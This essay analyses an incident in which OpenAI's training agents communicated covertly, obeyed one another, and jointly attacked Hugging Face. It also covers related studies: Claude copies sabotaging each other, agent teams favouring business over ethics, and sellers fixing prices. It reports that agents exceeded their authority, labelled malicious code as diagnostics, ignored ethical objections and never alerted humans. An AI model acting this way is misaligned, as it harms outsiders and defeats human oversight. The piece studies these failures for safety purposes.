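OpenAI believes its agents generalised from working in teams. It trains its models to delegate tasks to other agents and exchange messages through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate, for example by leaving the answer to one question in a web address and asking for the answer to another. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data between agents, rose sharply.

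This would explain why the agents were so eager to find one another. In a later experiment in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents asked others for help much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. The paper calls this crude evidence, and an instruction is a poor substitute for training. In another later experiment, in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 shared a board, and some lacked a key they needed. Eleven of the 35 agents without a key asked for it on the board, the first after about a minute. None of the 233 agents holding keys opened the board, so nobody received one. Agents from another company therefore asked for help much as OpenAI's did, but the agents that could have helped had no reason to look at the board. The agents on OpenAI's board were also mostly there because they were stuck, so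 they weren't typical of the tens of thousands that were running.

Learning to communicate doesn't by itself teach an agent to give up its score. Some commentators therefore infer that OpenAI trained groups of agents on the sum of their scores. Suppose five agents each earn a point for a correct answer and everyone receives the total. One agent has a 20% chance of answering correctly. If it gives up that chance to run an experiment that raises each of the other four agents' chances by 10 percentage points, the expected total changes by

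−0.2 + (4 × 0.1) = +0.2.

The agent would lose 0.2 under an individual reward but gains 0.2 under the shared one. Training on the shared reward would reinforce the sacrifice, much as kin selection favours costly help to relatives. Rewarding sub-agents for an orchestrator's success would not teach sacrifice as directly, because they have no answers of their own to give up.

Some transcripts fit this idea. KAM1196A justified its decision by the expected result for everyone, and other agents described their help as altruistic. The withdrawal of 49903 fits less well. An agent that valued every member's score equally would accept a 20% risk to its own score for even a 1% chance of helping a hundred others pass. But 49903 also thought the group already had most of the information it needed, so its withdrawal doesn't rule the idea out. OpenAI had shared rewards among the players of its Dota 2 team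 years earlier, but this shows only that it knew the method.

Agents may instead have learned to follow instructions from other agents. Some training methods reward sub-agents when the orchestrator succeeds, so a sub-agent can earn reward by obeying it even without knowing what the work is for. An agent trained this way might give up its own score because a message told it to. KAM1196A first agreed to its experiment with the words "We should obey collective." Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with the main coordinator. In another case, an agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI uses this case to show how agents could manipulate one another.

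Obedience can't explain all of the agents' behavior either. The first agents to leave programs behind for the scorer acted on a suggestion, before any recruiter had approached them. Only a quarter of the agents in the table mentioned an assignment, and agents sometimes ignored requests to wait.

Reciprocity, in which agents help others in the hope of getting help back, explains less. METR found a few explicit trades, such as two agents that each agreed to look after a file for the other, but these were a very small part of the messages. An agent about to end its run also couldn't get help back. Reciprocity could still explain some of the help between agents with days left to run.

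Almost all the agents were copies of one model, so they may have treated one another's success as their own. They often wrote about a "swarm" or a "collective", and *When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that such self-descriptions deserve attention. But copies don't always cooperate. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model had to convert one program into three different languages, without knowing at first about one another. They deleted one another's access, killed one another's processes and disguised their sabotage. Almost all runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The Claude copies had incompatible goals, whereas OpenAI's agents all wanted to fool the same scorer.

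The transcripts suggest that different agents helped for different reasons. Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that an apparent sacrifice can't show whether an agent values the others' success for its own sake or as a means to something else. They propose experiments in which these explanations predict different behaviour. For example, researchers could give an agent's copy a goal opposed to the agent's own. An agent that cares about its group should keep helping, while one that helps only because copies share its goals should stop. Researchers could also vary whether the other agent will find out about the help. If an agent helps less when the other won't find out, it was probably hoping for something in return.

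### Harm to outsiders

The agents' loyalty to one another did not extend to Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Many recognised that it was outside their task or unethical. One acknowledged this and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" (*Deviant Machines*, 2026).

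The group's rules did protect an outsider at least once. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked the group for consent to write to a researcher who controlled a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the message because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But the vetoing agent was itself hacking and probably took part in the attack.

METR found no agent that tried to report problems to a human, though between three and six considered it. Some thought it wasn't their task, some saw no way to do it, and some posted to the message board instead. Agents also misled the people they were attacking. One submitted malicious code to Hugging Face labeled as a temporary diagnostic. The agents policed one another mainly to keep their joint work running, which did little to protect anyone outside the group.

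Anderson's review of incidents describes a similar case in which Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

Cooperating agents can harm outsiders without breaking into anything. Shen and colleagues compared single Claude agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten were consulting tasks and two were software tasks. The teams consistently did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the bank's most profitable customers because it considered that predatory, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in poor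 areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically.

Loyalty to teammates was probably not the main cause. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, concentrated on those jobs and lost sight of the overall task. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. The methods a group uses to shut out a free-rider can therefore also shut out a member who objects to harming customers.

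Shen and colleagues still found an ethical gap when they excluded refusals, so the result did not depend on single agents refusing tasks more often. The gap varied by model, and on the consulting tasks it was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agent work, than for Opus 4.1. Changing the team's structure, for example from a hierarchy to a flat group, made little difference.

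In a pricing game run by Anthropic, the agents' cooperation was itself harmful. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. Customers in this kind of game buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down to about the wholesale price. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

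The sellers face a social dilemma. Suppose four sellers pay 10 per unit and charge 15, and 100 customers each buy one unit. Each seller earns 125. A seller that cuts its price to 14.90 gets every customer and earns 490, while the others earn nothing. Defection is therefore profitable for one round, though it may start a price war. Anthropic's agents avoided a price war without a team-level reward.

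A team-level reward would have made the collusion more stable. If the four sellers pooled their profits, each would get 125 by keeping to the agreed price and 122.50 if one of them undercut it. No seller would gain by undercutting, even for one round, so customers would lose the protection that undercutting would have given them and keep paying 5 more than the wholesale price.

To prevent this, developers have to count harm to outsiders separately. After the incident, OpenAI said it would extend reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour to more of its training, add training on actions that could harm third parties, and teach agents to be more careful with messages from unverified sources. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product.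 The agents in July did not have those instructions or that software.
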